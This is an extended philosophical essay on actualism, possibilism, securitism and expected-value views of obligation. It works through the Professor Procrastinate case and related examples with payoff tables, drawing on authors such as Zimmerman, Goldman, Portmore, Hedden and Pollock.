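Actualists and defenders of expected value can also disagree about what to do when the agent's character is not in question. Suppose a colleague offers to review the paper jointly with Procrastinate. If Procrastinate would follow through, the joint review is worth 6, because the comments would be a little weaker than hers alone. If she wouldn't, the joint review is worth −1, because the colleague's share would still reach the student, though late. She would follow through on the joint review if and only if she would follow through alone, and her credence that she would is 0.5.

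| Option | If she would follow through | If she would not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree alone | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Review jointly | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreeing alone has the best results if she would follow through, and declining has the best results if she wouldn't, so by the actualist's standard the joint review is never what she objectively ought to do. But as in the choice between two deadlines, she knows that the sensible option, here the joint review, isn't the best. It falls short of the best available result by 4 in one case and by 1 in the other, while either of the other options could fall short by 10.

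She would also go wrong if she tried to maximise her chance of doing what the actualist's standard requires. If her credence that she would follow through is 0.6, agreeing alone is more likely than not to be the right act, but its expected utility is 2, compared with 3.2 for the joint review, which is certain not to be the right act. If p is her follow-through probability, the expected utility is 7p − 1 for the joint review and 20p − 10 for agreeing alone, so the joint review is the best choice whenever p is between 1/7 (about 0.14) and 9/13 (about 0.69).

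Actualists can accept all this by applying their standard only to the objective ought and using expected utility for the subjective one. Feldman argues that turning to expected utility does not give utilitarians a good answer to the complaint that their theory is impractical. But Procrastinate has the figures she needs to calculate expected utility. If actualists did not let her use them, they could only advise her to do whichever of two acts would turn out better, and she can't tell which that is.

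### Whether there is a fact about what one would do

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do if she agreed. But if she declines, she never reaches the second choice, and it isn't obvious what makes it true that she would have chosen one way rather than the other.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there are enough such facts to support any theory that ranks acts by what would result from them. Suppose you helped an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. If you had gone to the pub, would the next coin toss have landed heads or tails? On the usual account, it would have landed heads if it lands heads in every possible situation where you go to the pub and things are otherwise as similar as possible to what actually happened. The same test applies to tails. The coin lands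 heads in some of those situations and tails in others so, as with the $100 bet, neither answer is true. Hájek calls both answers false, while the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls them indeterminate.

Hájek argues that the problem remains even if the laws of nature are deterministic, because "going to the pub" covers many slightly different acts. You might have arrived a millisecond earlier or later, and a difference that small can affect which children people later conceive, and so how well the rest of history goes. If so, there is no truth about how good the consequences of going to the pub would have been, and an act nobody performs has no definite "actual value". Actualists could reply by describing the act in finer detail, but Procrastinate can't choose the millisecond at which she says yes, so a description detailed enough to fix the outcome would not describe something she can choose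 to do.

Hájek imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions die if it lands heads. It is neither true that billions would die if he connected it nor true that they wouldn't. Someone who judges acts only by what would happen therefore can't properly explain why connecting the device is wrong, though the obvious explanation is the 1/2 chance that billions die.

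How much this affects Procrastinate depends on the details. Hájek makes a possible exception for chances close to 0 or 1, so there may be a fact about what a hopelessly unreliable professor would do. He also considers limiting the theory to short-term consequences described in general terms, and the student's job offer is one of those. But if Procrastinate could easily act either way, neither concession gives the actualist the fact she needs about what he would do.

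### Probabilism and the open future

Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* (2023) argues that there can't be any facts about what a person would freely do in the future. Their example is Stella, who has to decide whether to give Bob the first of two injections. Both together would cure him, the first alone would harm him, and he would stay ill without either.

Suppose it is already true today that if Stella were in certain circumstances, she would freely give the injection tomorrow, and suppose she is in those circumstances. Nobody can now do anything about what is already true today, or about the fact that these two truths together entail that she gives the injection. So nobody, Stella included, can act in such a way that she might not give it. But then she isn't free to refrain, which contradicts the supposition that she would act freely. This reasoning parallels the consequence argument,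 according to which nothing is up to us if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do.

The argument draws on Helen Steward's idea that to act freely is to settle a question that nothing has settled before. Cohen and Timmerman hold that until Jones acts, "Jones will do it" and "Jones will refrain" are both false. This is consistent with classical logic, because the negation of "Jones will do it" is only "it is not the case that Jones will do it", which doesn't entail "Jones will refrain".

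The argument works only if determinism is false and so is eternalism, the view that the future exists as much as the present does. People who think a determined act can still be free will not accept the argument, and according to the encyclopedia, most participants in the debate about Procrastinate seem to hold that view. One could also object that if a statement about tomorrow is true today, it is true because of what Stella does tomorrow, so its truth may still be up to her.

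Cohen and Timmerman replace facts about what Stella would do with objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone believes. On their view, probabilism, she ought to do whichever immediately available act has the greatest expected value, given the chances of her own later acts. They test it on three cases. The table shows each case with a 0.1 chance that she would give the second injection after the first. The last column gives the chance, calculated with the threshold formula, above which starting is better than doing nothing.

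| Case | Both injections | First only | Neither | Expected value of starting | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −8 | 0.5 |
| Doctor 2 | 10 | −10,000 | 0 | −8,999 | 0.999 |
| Doctor 3 | 10 | −10,000 | −9,999 | −8,999 | 0.0001 |

In Doctor 2, the first injection alone would kill Bob. In Doctor 3 it would also kill him, but he will die tomorrow anyway unless Stella cures him. If Stella would in fact stop after the first injection, actualists say she should not start in any of the three cases, and possibilists say she should start in all of them. Cohen and Timmerman think most people would want her to hold back in Doctor 2 and go ahead in Doctor 3. That is what she ought to do if there is only a chance that she would stop, and no fact about whether she would.

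The evidence from Doctor 3 is weaker than it looks, because readers have to suppose that Stella would certainly stop after the first injection. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that she would continue is enough to justify starting, so readers who don't quite believe she would stop will think she should try, whatever they think of actualism. Cohen and Timmerman would answer that nobody can coherently suppose that she would certainly stop, since on their view there are no such facts about free acts.

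They also claim that probabilism avoids the charge of excusing people from their duties. They reason that if there is no chance that Stella would give the second injection, then she can't give it, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't. This doesn't help in Doctor 1 when the chance that she would give it is 0.1. Stella is then able to give both injections, but under probabilism she still has no duty to start, because she would probably not finish. Defenders of expected value face the same objection.

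### What expected utility requires

Under probabilism, if Procrastinate's chance of following through is 0.5, the joint review is what she objectively ought to do, because it has the greatest expected value. But if she is unsure of the chance, what she objectively ought to do can again differ from what has the greatest expected utility given her credences. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. At 0.9, agreeing alone is worth 8 and the joint review 5.3. At 0.1, declining is worth 0 and the joint review −0.3. So she knows that the joint review isn't what she objectively ought to do, even though it has the greatest expected utility, at 2.5.

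She can go on using credences even if free acts have no objective chances, as some philosophers, including Lara Buchak and Leigh Vicens, hold. As with the evening course, she needs only a probability for each outcome of each thing she can do now. Gallow compares how much different causal decision theorists assume to supply these probabilities. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume there is a fact about what would result from each option, while Lewis and Skyrms assume only a fact about the chances. Sobel, one of the first actualists, later developed a theory that requires neither, as did the philosopher James Joyce.

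Joyce allows that the chances may be indeterminate, and then requires only that the agent's probability stay within certain limits. Suppose Procrastinate has credence 0.5 that if she agreed she would have a definite chance of 0.6 of writing the review, and credence 0.5 that she would have no definite chance. The lower limit is her expectation of the chance that she would write it, counting only the case where that chance is definite, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The upper limit is one minus her expectation, counted the same way, of the chance that she wouldn't, which is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Her probability that she would write the review if she agreed can therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

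If she can only agree alone or decline, these limits don't settle which is better, because the threshold of 0.5 lies between them. If the joint review is also available, she can rule out declining, which is best only if her probability is below 0.14. She should review jointly if her probability is below about 0.69 and agree alone if it is above.

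## Possibilism: judging an act by the best course it can begin

Possibilists think Procrastinate doesn't need any of these probabilities. She can agree and then write the review, both steps are up to her, and nothing else she can do would turn out as well. A forecast that she won't write it only concerns how she will use her own freedom. Possibilists hold that it doesn't remove her duty, just as a thief's certainty that he will steal doesn't make it permissible for him to steal.

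Zimmerman (1996), in *Actualism and possibilism*, reaches this verdict in a nearly identical case, holding that Rick ought to accept an invitation to review a book even though he wouldn't submit the review on time. Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman, Richmond Thomason and Lloyd Humberstone have also defended possibilism.

### The definition and what it preserves

Goldman pointed out that a person can have a duty now to do something later, and asked for principles to determine when she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the possibilist principle as the view that a person ought to do an act at a given time exactly when she can do it then and it is part of the best series of acts she can perform from that time until the end of her life. "Can" is meant in the broad sense of Goldman's test for ability, so a later step counts if she would be able to take it when she reached it.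 In Feldman's version, which uses possible worlds (complete ways things might go), a person ought to bring something about if it happens in some world still open to her and no open world without it is as good.

Cohen and Timmerman explain that a possibilist recognises one basic duty, to carry out the best whole course, and that every other duty depends on it. For example, Procrastinate ought to agree only because the best course starts with agreeing, even though agreeing would in fact do harm.

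Possibilists can therefore keep the rule that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. If the best course contains both agreeing and reviewing, it contains agreeing. Her duties can't conflict either, since they are all parts of one course, or of every best course if several are tied. Prawitz and Westphal already used this idea in their replies to Castañeda, which are perhaps the earliest defences of possibilism, according to the encyclopedia. However, possibilists have to give up the principle that a person ought to do the act that would itself have the best results.

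Another argument for possibilism appeals to responsibility. White, who defends self-prediction, sets out the worry that someone who treats her future choices as features of her situation to be managed dissociates herself from her agency and in a way denies responsibility for what she chooses. The worry does not arise for compulsive behaviour, because a person can control that only indirectly and no one could expect her to do more than manage it. But Procrastinate is not compulsive, and possibilists think that she should take responsibility for the review by writing it.

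Possibilism is demanding. Timmerman points out in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem* that it implies that anyone who does less good than she could over her whole life acts wrongly at some point.

### When doing one's duty leads to the worst outcome

If Procrastinate does what possibilists say she ought to do today, the student will end up with no job. Cohen and Timmerman describe a case with higher stakes, in which Alice's ex-partner has invited her to his wedding. She could go and stay sober, which would be best. But whatever she decides beforehand, if she went she would drink, drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists have to say that she ought to go, no matter how many people she would kill.

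Greenspan and Zimmerman reply by distinguishing conditional from unconditional obligations. A conditional obligation is what a person ought to do supposing that something is true. To find it, we set aside every course on which the supposition is false and pick the best of the rest. If we suppose that Procrastinate doesn't write the review, we set aside the course worth 10, which leaves declining, worth 0, and agreeing but neglecting the paper, worth −10. She ought to decline on that supposition, but her unconditional obligation is still to agree.

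Possibilists deny that the truth of the supposition gives Procrastinate an unconditional duty to decline, because she can still make it false. Similarly, if a man is going to kill his rival, then given that he will, he ought to do it painlessly, but nobody would conclude that he ought to kill him painlessly. If an injury had made it impossible for Procrastinate to write the review, however, no course open to her would include writing it, and she would have an unconditional duty to decline.

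This makes the possibilist's statements consistent, but it doesn't settle which of them Procrastinate should act on. Her case also differs from the killer's. He can do everything his unconditional duty requires by putting down the knife now. Procrastinate can only agree today, and agreeing is useful only if she follows through next week, which nothing she does today will guarantee.

Michael McKinsey tried to say more about second-best conduct by ranking duties. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Ben can press one of three buttons or none. Pressing none kills nobody, while the first, second and third buttons kill one, two and three people respectively. Ben presses the third, so he fails in a primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first button and a tertiary duty to press the second. Had he pressed the second, he would have failed in only the first two duties. Similarly,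 Procrastinate has a primary duty to agree and write the review and, since she won't write it, a secondary duty to decline. She fails in only the primary duty if she declines, but in both if she agrees and doesn't write the review. McKinsey can therefore explain why declining is the lesser wrong. But Procrastinate has the secondary duty only because she won't write the review, so that duty depends on the forecast that possibilists wanted to exclude.

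### What a friend should tell her

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree, and the friend knows that Procrastinate would almost certainly neglect the paper. Surely the friend should tell her to decline. But then it seems odd to say that she ought to agree.

Feldman and Erik Carlson agree that the friend should say this but deny that it is true. The friend, like everyone else, ought to do the best he can. He can't make Procrastinate write the review, so the best he can do is get her to decline. Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

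The example shows that useful advice can be false, but it differs from Procrastinate's case. Advice to the child works because he disobeys it, whereas Procrastinate's friend hopes she will do what he recommends. An example from Littlejohn, in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests a better reply. A student would do best to go to law school, but her adviser knows she won't apply, so he recommends a highly ranked graduate programme in philosophy. We can take him to be telling her what she ought to do given that she won't do what is best. If we read the friend's advice to Procrastinate the same way, as a statement of her conditional obligation, it is true.

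Neither reply helps her if she has nobody to ask. The friend may treat the review as outside his control, but possibilists don't allow Procrastinate to treat it as outside hers. She might have the same evidence as her friend and care as much about the student, yet have to conclude that she ought to do what he would be right to try to talk her out of.

### Plane Tickets

Christopher Woodard argued in 2009 that possibilism looks much less plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In his case, Plane Tickets, Smith is somewhat afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a ticket and board the plane, second best to buy no ticket, and worst to buy one and stay on the ground. But if she bought one, she would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy a ticket. If predictions about one's own conduct matter to prudence, possibilists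 need to explain why they don't matter to morality.

Zimmerman replies that they treat the two alike, because what matters in both is what a person can control. Adding a friend, Fred, who will be deeply disappointed if Smith doesn't come gives her a moral reason to fly but doesn't change her control over whether she boards. So she ought to buy the ticket in both versions. This removes the asymmetry, but only by accepting the advice that Woodard found incredible. Zimmerman can soften that advice by adding that, given that she won't board, she ought not to buy.

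Two features of the case may make it look worse for possibilists than it is. First, some readers will assume that Smith's fear would make her unable to board. If so, boarding is not an option for her, and possibilists agree that she should save her money. Second, the case stipulates that she would not board. Without that stipulation, if the trip is worth 10 to her and a wasted ticket −2, the ticket is worth buying in expected value as long as her chance of boarding is above 2/12, or about 0.17. According to the encyclopedia, opinion on prudential cases is mixed, since some theorists of rational choice doubt that a person must settle for a worse plan because of what will tempt her later.

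### Zimmerman's prospective version

In his 1996 book, Zimmerman was inclined to treat obligation as objective. Littlejohn reports that examples by Donald Regan changed Zimmerman's mind. In these examples, as in Procrastinate's choice between two deadlines, the sensible option is certain not to be the best one.

Zimmerman (2008), in *Prospective possibilism*, therefore combined possibilism with a standard based on evidence. The formulation quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* compares maximal courses of action, which extend as far into the future as the person can act. She ought to do an act if, for every such course that excludes it, some course that includes it is prospectively better, meaning that it has more "expectable value". Smith explains in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* that the probabilities used to calculate this value are the degrees of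 belief that the person's evidence warrants, whatever she actually believes. The calculation also allows for her uncertainty about how valuable the outcomes are.

A course already specifies everything the person will choose, so the calculation leaves out the probability that she will choose it. Zimmerman's final formulation is about attempts rather than completed acts, so it does include the chance that she will try and fail.

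| What Procrastinate is unsure of | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Whether the student's other reader would give good comments | Yes |
| Whether an excellent review would lead to a first-rate offer | Yes |
| How much better a first-rate offer is than a second-rate one | Yes |
| Whether illness would defeat her if she tried to write the review | Yes |
| Whether she would choose to write it | No |

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the courses as ranked by how likely they are to happen. If that included how likely she is to choose them, agreeing and then reviewing could rank below declining just because she is lazy, and the view would no longer be possibilist.

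The last two rows of the table can lead to opposite verdicts for two people who are equally unlikely to produce the review. Suppose one professor would certainly try to write it, but illness leaves her only a 0.25 chance of finishing. Another is healthy but has only a 0.25 chance of choosing to write it. For the ill professor, agreeing and trying is worth 2.5 − 7.5 = −5, so she ought to decline. For the healthy professor, agreeing and reviewing is worth 10, so she ought to agree. A possibilist will say, correctly, that the healthy professor has no excuse, but the student would still be better off if that professor declined.

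People often don't know which kind of professor they are. Someone who has missed fifteen of twenty deadlines may wonder whether she was lazy or depressed. Under possibilism, she can treat her record as evidence that she would fail if she tried, but not as a forecast of her choices. She therefore has to decide how much of it reflects laziness and how much reflects depression.

Littlejohn raises a related problem about mistakes. A doctor has a safe drug worth 40 and two others, one of which would cure the patient (80) while the other would kill the patient (−200). A statistics professor will tell the doctor which one cures if she can solve a probability problem. If she gets it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. She answers 75%, which is correct, and he names drug A. Her evidence, properly worked through, shows that drug A cures, but giving it would be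 reckless if she is bad at arithmetic. If r is her credence that her answer was right, drug A has a (1 + r)/2 chance of being the cure and an expected value of 140r − 60. This exceeds the safe drug's 40 only if r is above about 0.71.

Zimmerman could allow her to use r. A person's doubts about her own reasoning would then affect what she ought to do, while her doubts about her own will would still be excluded. He can defend this distinction by arguing that nobody chooses to make a mistake in arithmetic. But he concedes, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that he has no worked-out account of what evidence is available to a person, so it is hard to say how his view applies to cases like this one.

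### Two "oughts"

Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, try to keep what is right in both actualism and possibilism by recognising two moral "oughts". They develop two versions, Dual Obligations Hybridism and Single Obligation Hybridism, and Timmerman favours the second. On that version, a person's moral obligation is what possibilists say it is, and it determines whether she acts wrongly. A separate practical "ought" guides her decision. In this practical sense, she should fulfil her obligation, or do something permissible that goes beyond it, if she can ensure now that she will. Otherwise, she should do the least bad thing under her control now.

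In Timmerman's example, Selfish Sally has $500. If she keeps it today, she could give it to a charity tomorrow and save three lives. But whatever she intends now, she would spend it on a concert ticket tomorrow instead and save nobody. If she buys the ticket today, the profits will save two lives. She is morally obligated to keep the money, but practically she ought to buy the ticket now. By buying it, she does wrong today to stop herself from doing something worse tomorrow, and others can still blame her for it.

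The hybrid view gives Sally an answer, but when the two "oughts" conflict, that answer comes entirely from the practical one. She could work out what to do today without considering her moral obligation, which would matter only when she or others judged her. She may also feel that she asked what she morally ought to do and was advised to do something else. Zimmerman's case for his prospective view assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall, but Sally has to do this if she follows the practical "ought". Timmerman and Cohen could answer that a fully conscientious person would give the money tomorrow and so would never face the conflict.

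They also count the moral obligation's stability as an advantage, since fulfilling it today never removes the duty to continue fulfilling it tomorrow. The practical "ought" is less stable. In one version of Cohen and Timmerman's wedding case, Alice would spend the evening playing video games if she declined, though doing research would be better. The best course she can now ensure includes the games, but once she is at home she ought to do the research. This change does not affect whether she should decline today.

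Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Sally knows what she would do tomorrow, but few people know this about themselves. Suppose she were only 70% confident that she would give the money away. Keeping it would then save 2.1 lives on average, but she couldn't ensure that it would save any. The definition of the practical "ought" doesn't settle how to rank such a gamble against saving two lives for certain. By expected value, she should keep the money whenever the probability that she would give it away tomorrow is above 2/3. Cohen and Timmerman later made chances central in *Probabilism*, which replaces both "oughts" with a single obligation.

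## Securitism: judging only what one can settle by deciding now

Timmerman and Cohen hold that what Sally can ensure now settles what she practically ought to do, but not what she is morally obligated to do. Securitists think it settles her moral obligation too. On their view, Procrastinate has a present option that includes writing the review only if some intention she could form today would lead her to write it. If there is such an intention, she should form it and agree to write the review. If she would neglect the paper whatever she intended today, she should decline, as actualists also say.

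### Goldman's two accounts of ability

Goldman came to this position by changing her mind about ability. Procrastinate passes her 1976 step-by-step test even if nothing Procrastinate intends today would get the review written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman came to think it pointless to assess such courses of action, because people can't make practical use of an instruction to follow them. In 1978 she proposed that a person is able now to do something later if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to.

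Some philosophers object that people don't directly control what they want, so what Procrastinate would do with different wants may reveal little about what she can do. Later accounts of ability refer to actions instead. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose that John can swim across a river if there is some action practically available to him and he would swim across if he tried that action. The action need not be the swim itself. Similarly, Procrastinate might fail if she simply intended to write the review, but succeed if she intended to meet the student on Friday.

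### Why the options have to be specific

Goldman also noticed that actualism can go wrong about simultaneous acts. A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, though less if she also accelerated. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck. She is about to change lanes without accelerating, and she wouldn't accelerate even if she stayed in her lane. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems that she ought to accelerate, and since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems that she ought to stay in her lane. But if she did both, she would hit the truck.

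Goldman's solution is to compare only complete descriptions of what the driver could do now. Staying in lane at her present speed is the best of the four combinations, so she ought to do that. Her being about to do something else with the wheel or the pedal doesn't count against this option, because she can still change both.

The 1978 principle treats courses of action over time in the same way. A person ought to follow the best course she is able to follow, in the new sense of "able". Each course specifies everything she does now and continues only as far as an intention she could form now would take her. A possibilist also allows courses that need a new intention at every step.

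Securitists and actualists disagree when Procrastinate would neglect the paper only because of what she now intends. In a version of the case that the encyclopedia adapts from Douglas Portmore, she would accept only to harm the student with a false promise. She ought to decline under Goldman's earlier, actualist principle, but under the 1978 principle she ought to accept and write the review, because she would do both if she now decided to.

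The example doesn't depend on malice. Perhaps Procrastinate would write the review if she firmly resolved to today, but she isn't disposed to make that resolution and would accept with only a vague hope of finding the time. Securitists tell her to make the resolution. Actualists couldn't reach the same verdict just by assessing decisions instead of outward acts. If she decided to accept, she would do so without resolving to write, so "deciding to accept" would still come out worse than declining. Actualists would have to assess "deciding to accept and write the review" as an option of its own, and refuse to give a separate verdict on "deciding to accept".

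Like McKinsey, Goldman keeps the actualist's verdict as a secondary obligation, which applies if Procrastinate isn't going to agree and write the review.

### Portmore's version and Ross's

Sobel used the word "securable" in 1976 for the lives that his actualist theory compares. Portmore (2011) built his account on a stricter notion. A course of action is "scrupulously securable" if the person would follow it given certain intentions and background attitudes that she has the capacity to have, and that she would have if she knew the relevant facts and responded to them as she should. An act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course of this kind. Portmore therefore judges whole courses first, as possibilists do, but from a smaller set. The duties he derives can't conflict.

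The requirement about attitudes excludes courses of action that a person would follow only if she had an irrational attitude. In Portmore's example, Doug would eat a healthy meal at six o'clock rather than pizza only if, at two o'clock, he irrationally believed that his life depended on it. He has no duty to believe that, so at two o'clock he has no duty to eat the healthy meal. But a person needn't be able to intend every part of a course of action. A new student can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't studied, but she can secure a doctorate if what she can intend now would lead to one.

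Jacob Ross objected that this view can give a person a duty that vanishes when the time comes to act on it. Suppose a good woman will be kidnapped and corrupted, and in five years she will face a choice between killing nobody, one person or two. The best result she can secure by forming an intention today is that she kills one. When the time comes, though, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore has to say that, as of today, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that in five years she ought to kill nobody. Ross instead requires her to do the best she can at each moment. She then never has a duty to kill, although today she should still form whatever intention would limit the deaths. Portmore's defenders reply that a duty today to kill nobody in five years would concede too much to possibilists, because nothing she can do today would ensure that she kills nobody. The two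 views give her the same guidance at both times, so the dispute is mainly about when a duty to act later begins.

### Decisions as the options

Goldman and Portmore were writing about the objective ought, and Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches a similar position about the subjective ought. Expected utility ranks options but doesn't determine which options an agent has. For example, "Someone cured cancer two weeks ago" has enormous expected utility, but nobody has the option of making it true.

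Hedden proposes three constraints on options. A person must be able to take an option, she must believe she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. His example is Jane, a hiker who is able to ford a raging creek but seriously doubts it. If fording the creek were one of her options, its expected utility would cover only the cases in which she gets across, giving no weight to the possibility that she tries and is swept away. If another hiker with the same beliefs and desires couldn't get across, it would be strange to tell one of them to ford the creek and the other to turn back, since neither could know which advice was meant for her.

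Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she is now able to make. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the value of that decision reflects the risk of being swept away. Procrastinate doesn't have the option of agreeing and reviewing the paper, though she may have the option of deciding to do so. Hedden illustrates this with Michael Bratman's view that people can make any decision they don't believe would be ineffective. If Procrastinate is convinced that she would never write the review, she can't decide to write it, and her best option is to decide to decline. Even if she could decide to write it, that decision would have low expected utility.

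On Bratman's view, unfounded pessimism can therefore deprive a person of a good option. Hedden can say that such a person is irrational for holding the belief, but not for acting on it.

### Valuing attempts

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, starts from the same difficulty. Suppose you are choosing between a film and a book, and there is a 50% chance that a bus strike will keep you from the cinema. The strike doesn't affect the expected value of going to the film, because that value is calculated on the assumption that you get there. If the film is worth 10, the book 6 and a wasted walk to the bus stop 0, going to the film looks better than reading, but trying to go is worth only 5.

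Pollock denies that our options are decisions. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife even if she would be excited once he was running, and he thinks her anger at the decision is irrelevant to whether he should run. Hedden thinks such effects count. If you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who oversleep, you should count the punishment against deciding to stay at home. Hedden seems right, because you can't choose to oversleep, and Pollock can't run without deciding to. The value of deciding to run can include both the anger and the later excitement.

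Trying isn't always possible either. If someone shows you a wooden block and then burns it, you can't even try to paint it red. Pollock therefore multiplies the value of an attempt by the probability that one will be able to make it. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. You have a 50% chance of being able to try A, which is sure to succeed if you try it and would bring another $10. B is certain to bring another $1. If we discount the totals, A scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B scores 11, which is the wrong way round. We should discount only what each attempt would add, so that A scores 5 and B scores 1. In general,

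value of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)],

where EV is expected value and "do nothing" means attempting none of the alternatives. Pollock proves that ranking acts in this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can".

How this applies to Procrastinate depends on when her attempt begins. If it begins when she agrees, giving up next week is one way it can fail, and with a 0.25 probability of following through, the attempt is worth −5. If it begins only when she sits down to write, the calculation leaves out the chance that she never sits down, and she gets the possibilist's advice to agree. Pollock leans towards leaving it out. He describes deciding to go to the grocery store and then being distracted all afternoon, and he thinks the likelihood of this doesn't bear on whether he should go. That is plausible for groceries,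 where little depends on the decision alone. But once Procrastinate agrees, the student stops looking for another reader, so her attempt should count from today.

### Can anyone be certain of her options?

Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden's constraints can't all be true. Suppose you are deciding whether to invest your savings wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to you, a guardian angel would alter your brain if you were about to choose the woodchipper. You buy the tickets. The case follows a pattern that Harry Frankfurt made famous, in which a hidden being would intervene if someone were about to choose differently, but never has to. Hedden had said that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whose decisions such a being stands ready to block, but you still deserve criticism for not investing. It is more natural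 to say that the angel has removed only the woodchipper from your options, in which case your options depend on something outside your mind.

Hedden later limited the exemption to cases where the being would block the option that seems best. Koon replies that even if a mischievous imp would stop you from investing, it would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

Koon also gives a general argument against requiring that options depend only on a person's state of mind. Whatever your state of mind, someone else could be in exactly the same state when a bus is about to kill her. She has no time to carry out any decision, so by the ability constraint she has no options. If people in the same state of mind must have the same options, you have none either, and neither does anyone else. Since people clearly do have options, Koon gives up the requirement.

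This defeats Hedden's argument that options must be decisions, but it doesn't make next week's review a present option. Koon proposes that an option specifies what a person does over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under her control. Koon allows options to extend further into the future when the person is resolute enough and her circumstances are stable, which is close to what securitists say.

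Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that describing an option as a decision doesn't remove all uncertainty, because people can be unsure what they have decided or whether they have decided anything. Ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. A marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and "he decides to shoot at the target" fits many of them. Schwarz suggests looking at how engineers model a robot. Its options are the commands it can send to its motors, each with its own label, and it learns from experience what tends to follow each command. After one command, the robot might have a 0.8 probability of moving left and a 0.2 probability of staying where it is, and these probabilities change if the floor is slippery. On Schwarz's account, human decisions are likewise inner states that control behaviour, and people learn what usually follows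 from them.

### Resolving, and the chance of following through

We can treat Procrastinate's resolutions in this way. Suppose she would have a 0.7 chance of writing the review if she agreed with a fixed resolution to write it, and a 0.2 chance if she agreed without one. She thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that she would make the resolution if she agreed. Her follow-through probability for agreeing, with nothing more specified, is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3.

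| What she does today | Chance of a review | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a fixed resolution | 0.7 | 4 |
| Agrees without one | 0.2 | −6 |
| Agrees (nothing more specified) | 0.3 | −4 |
| Declines | none in time to help | 0 |

If she compares only agreeing and declining, she should decline, but if she also considers agreeing and making a firm resolution, she should do that. Relying on the figure of 0.3 is a probabilistic version of the driver's mistake, because the figure includes her credence about whether she will make the resolution, which she can settle now.

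A description can also be too specific. "Agreeing with a resolution that will succeed" has an expected utility of 10, but Procrastinate can't choose it, because she doesn't know which of her resolutions will succeed. Schwarz makes the same point with a berry that may be a blueberry or may be poisonous. Someone can choose to eat the berry, but "eating a blueberry" doesn't properly describe her option, because it leaves out the risk of poison. Procrastinate should treat two ways of agreeing as separate options if she can choose between them at will, and she should assign probabilities to any other differences.

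### Whether securitists still excuse too much

Critics, including Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel, say that securitism still lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. It excuses a professor whose resolutions never last, but not one who plans to neglect the paper and would write the review if she resolved to. Yet the first professor's fault may be just as serious, and by Goldman's older test she too is able to write the review. Securitism still implies that the murderer who would otherwise kill ten people ought to kill one now, if nothing he could intend now would stop him later.

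Securitists reply that a person should treat the parts of her future that she can't secure as she treats other people's conduct, taking them into account without assuming they will go well. Hedden adds that someone can do what she ought and still deserve criticism. If Procrastinate declines because she is weak-willed, she is at fault for lacking control over her later self. If she trusts herself less than her evidence warrants, her belief is at fault. She escapes criticism altogether only if she has good but misleading evidence of weakness and did nothing wrong to bring that evidence about.

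The excuse also covers fewer people than the examples suggest. It applies only if nothing a person could properly intend today, such as asking a colleague to check on her or arranging the Friday meeting, would get the review written. Some people could still write the review next week but can do nothing today to make sure of it. Possibilists will insist that these people have a duty to agree, and securitists have to deny it.

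### When a resolution might not work

Securability is all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply when a resolution would probably work but might not. A fixed resolution with a 0.7 chance of working wouldn't ensure the review. If that means the review isn't securable, Procrastinate has to decline, although agreeing resolutely has an expected utility of 4.

No single probability cut-off for counting a course as securable suits every case. Suppose securitists set it at 0.95. In Doctor 2, where stopping after the first injection would kill Bob, a doctor with a 0.98 chance of giving the second would meet the cut-off, yet the expected value of starting is 9.8 − 200 = −190.2. In Doctor 3, where Bob will die without treatment, a doctor with a 0.5 chance of giving the second injection would not meet it, though she clearly ought to start.

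Securitists could also say there is always a fact about whether a resolution would work, and that Procrastinate doesn't know it. That may be enough to settle what she objectively ought to do, but she still needs a way to decide. Hedden's theory has a similar gap. Koon reports that Hedden later dropped the requirement that people believe they can take their options, because he had found no answer to the objection that decision theory can't accommodate uncertainty about what one's options are.

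The simplest repair is to keep the securitist's requirement that present decisions be fully described, and to rank those decisions by expected utility. Securitism then becomes a version of the expected-value view that restricts which probabilities count. Procrastinate may use her credence that a resolution would fail, but not her credence that she won't make one.

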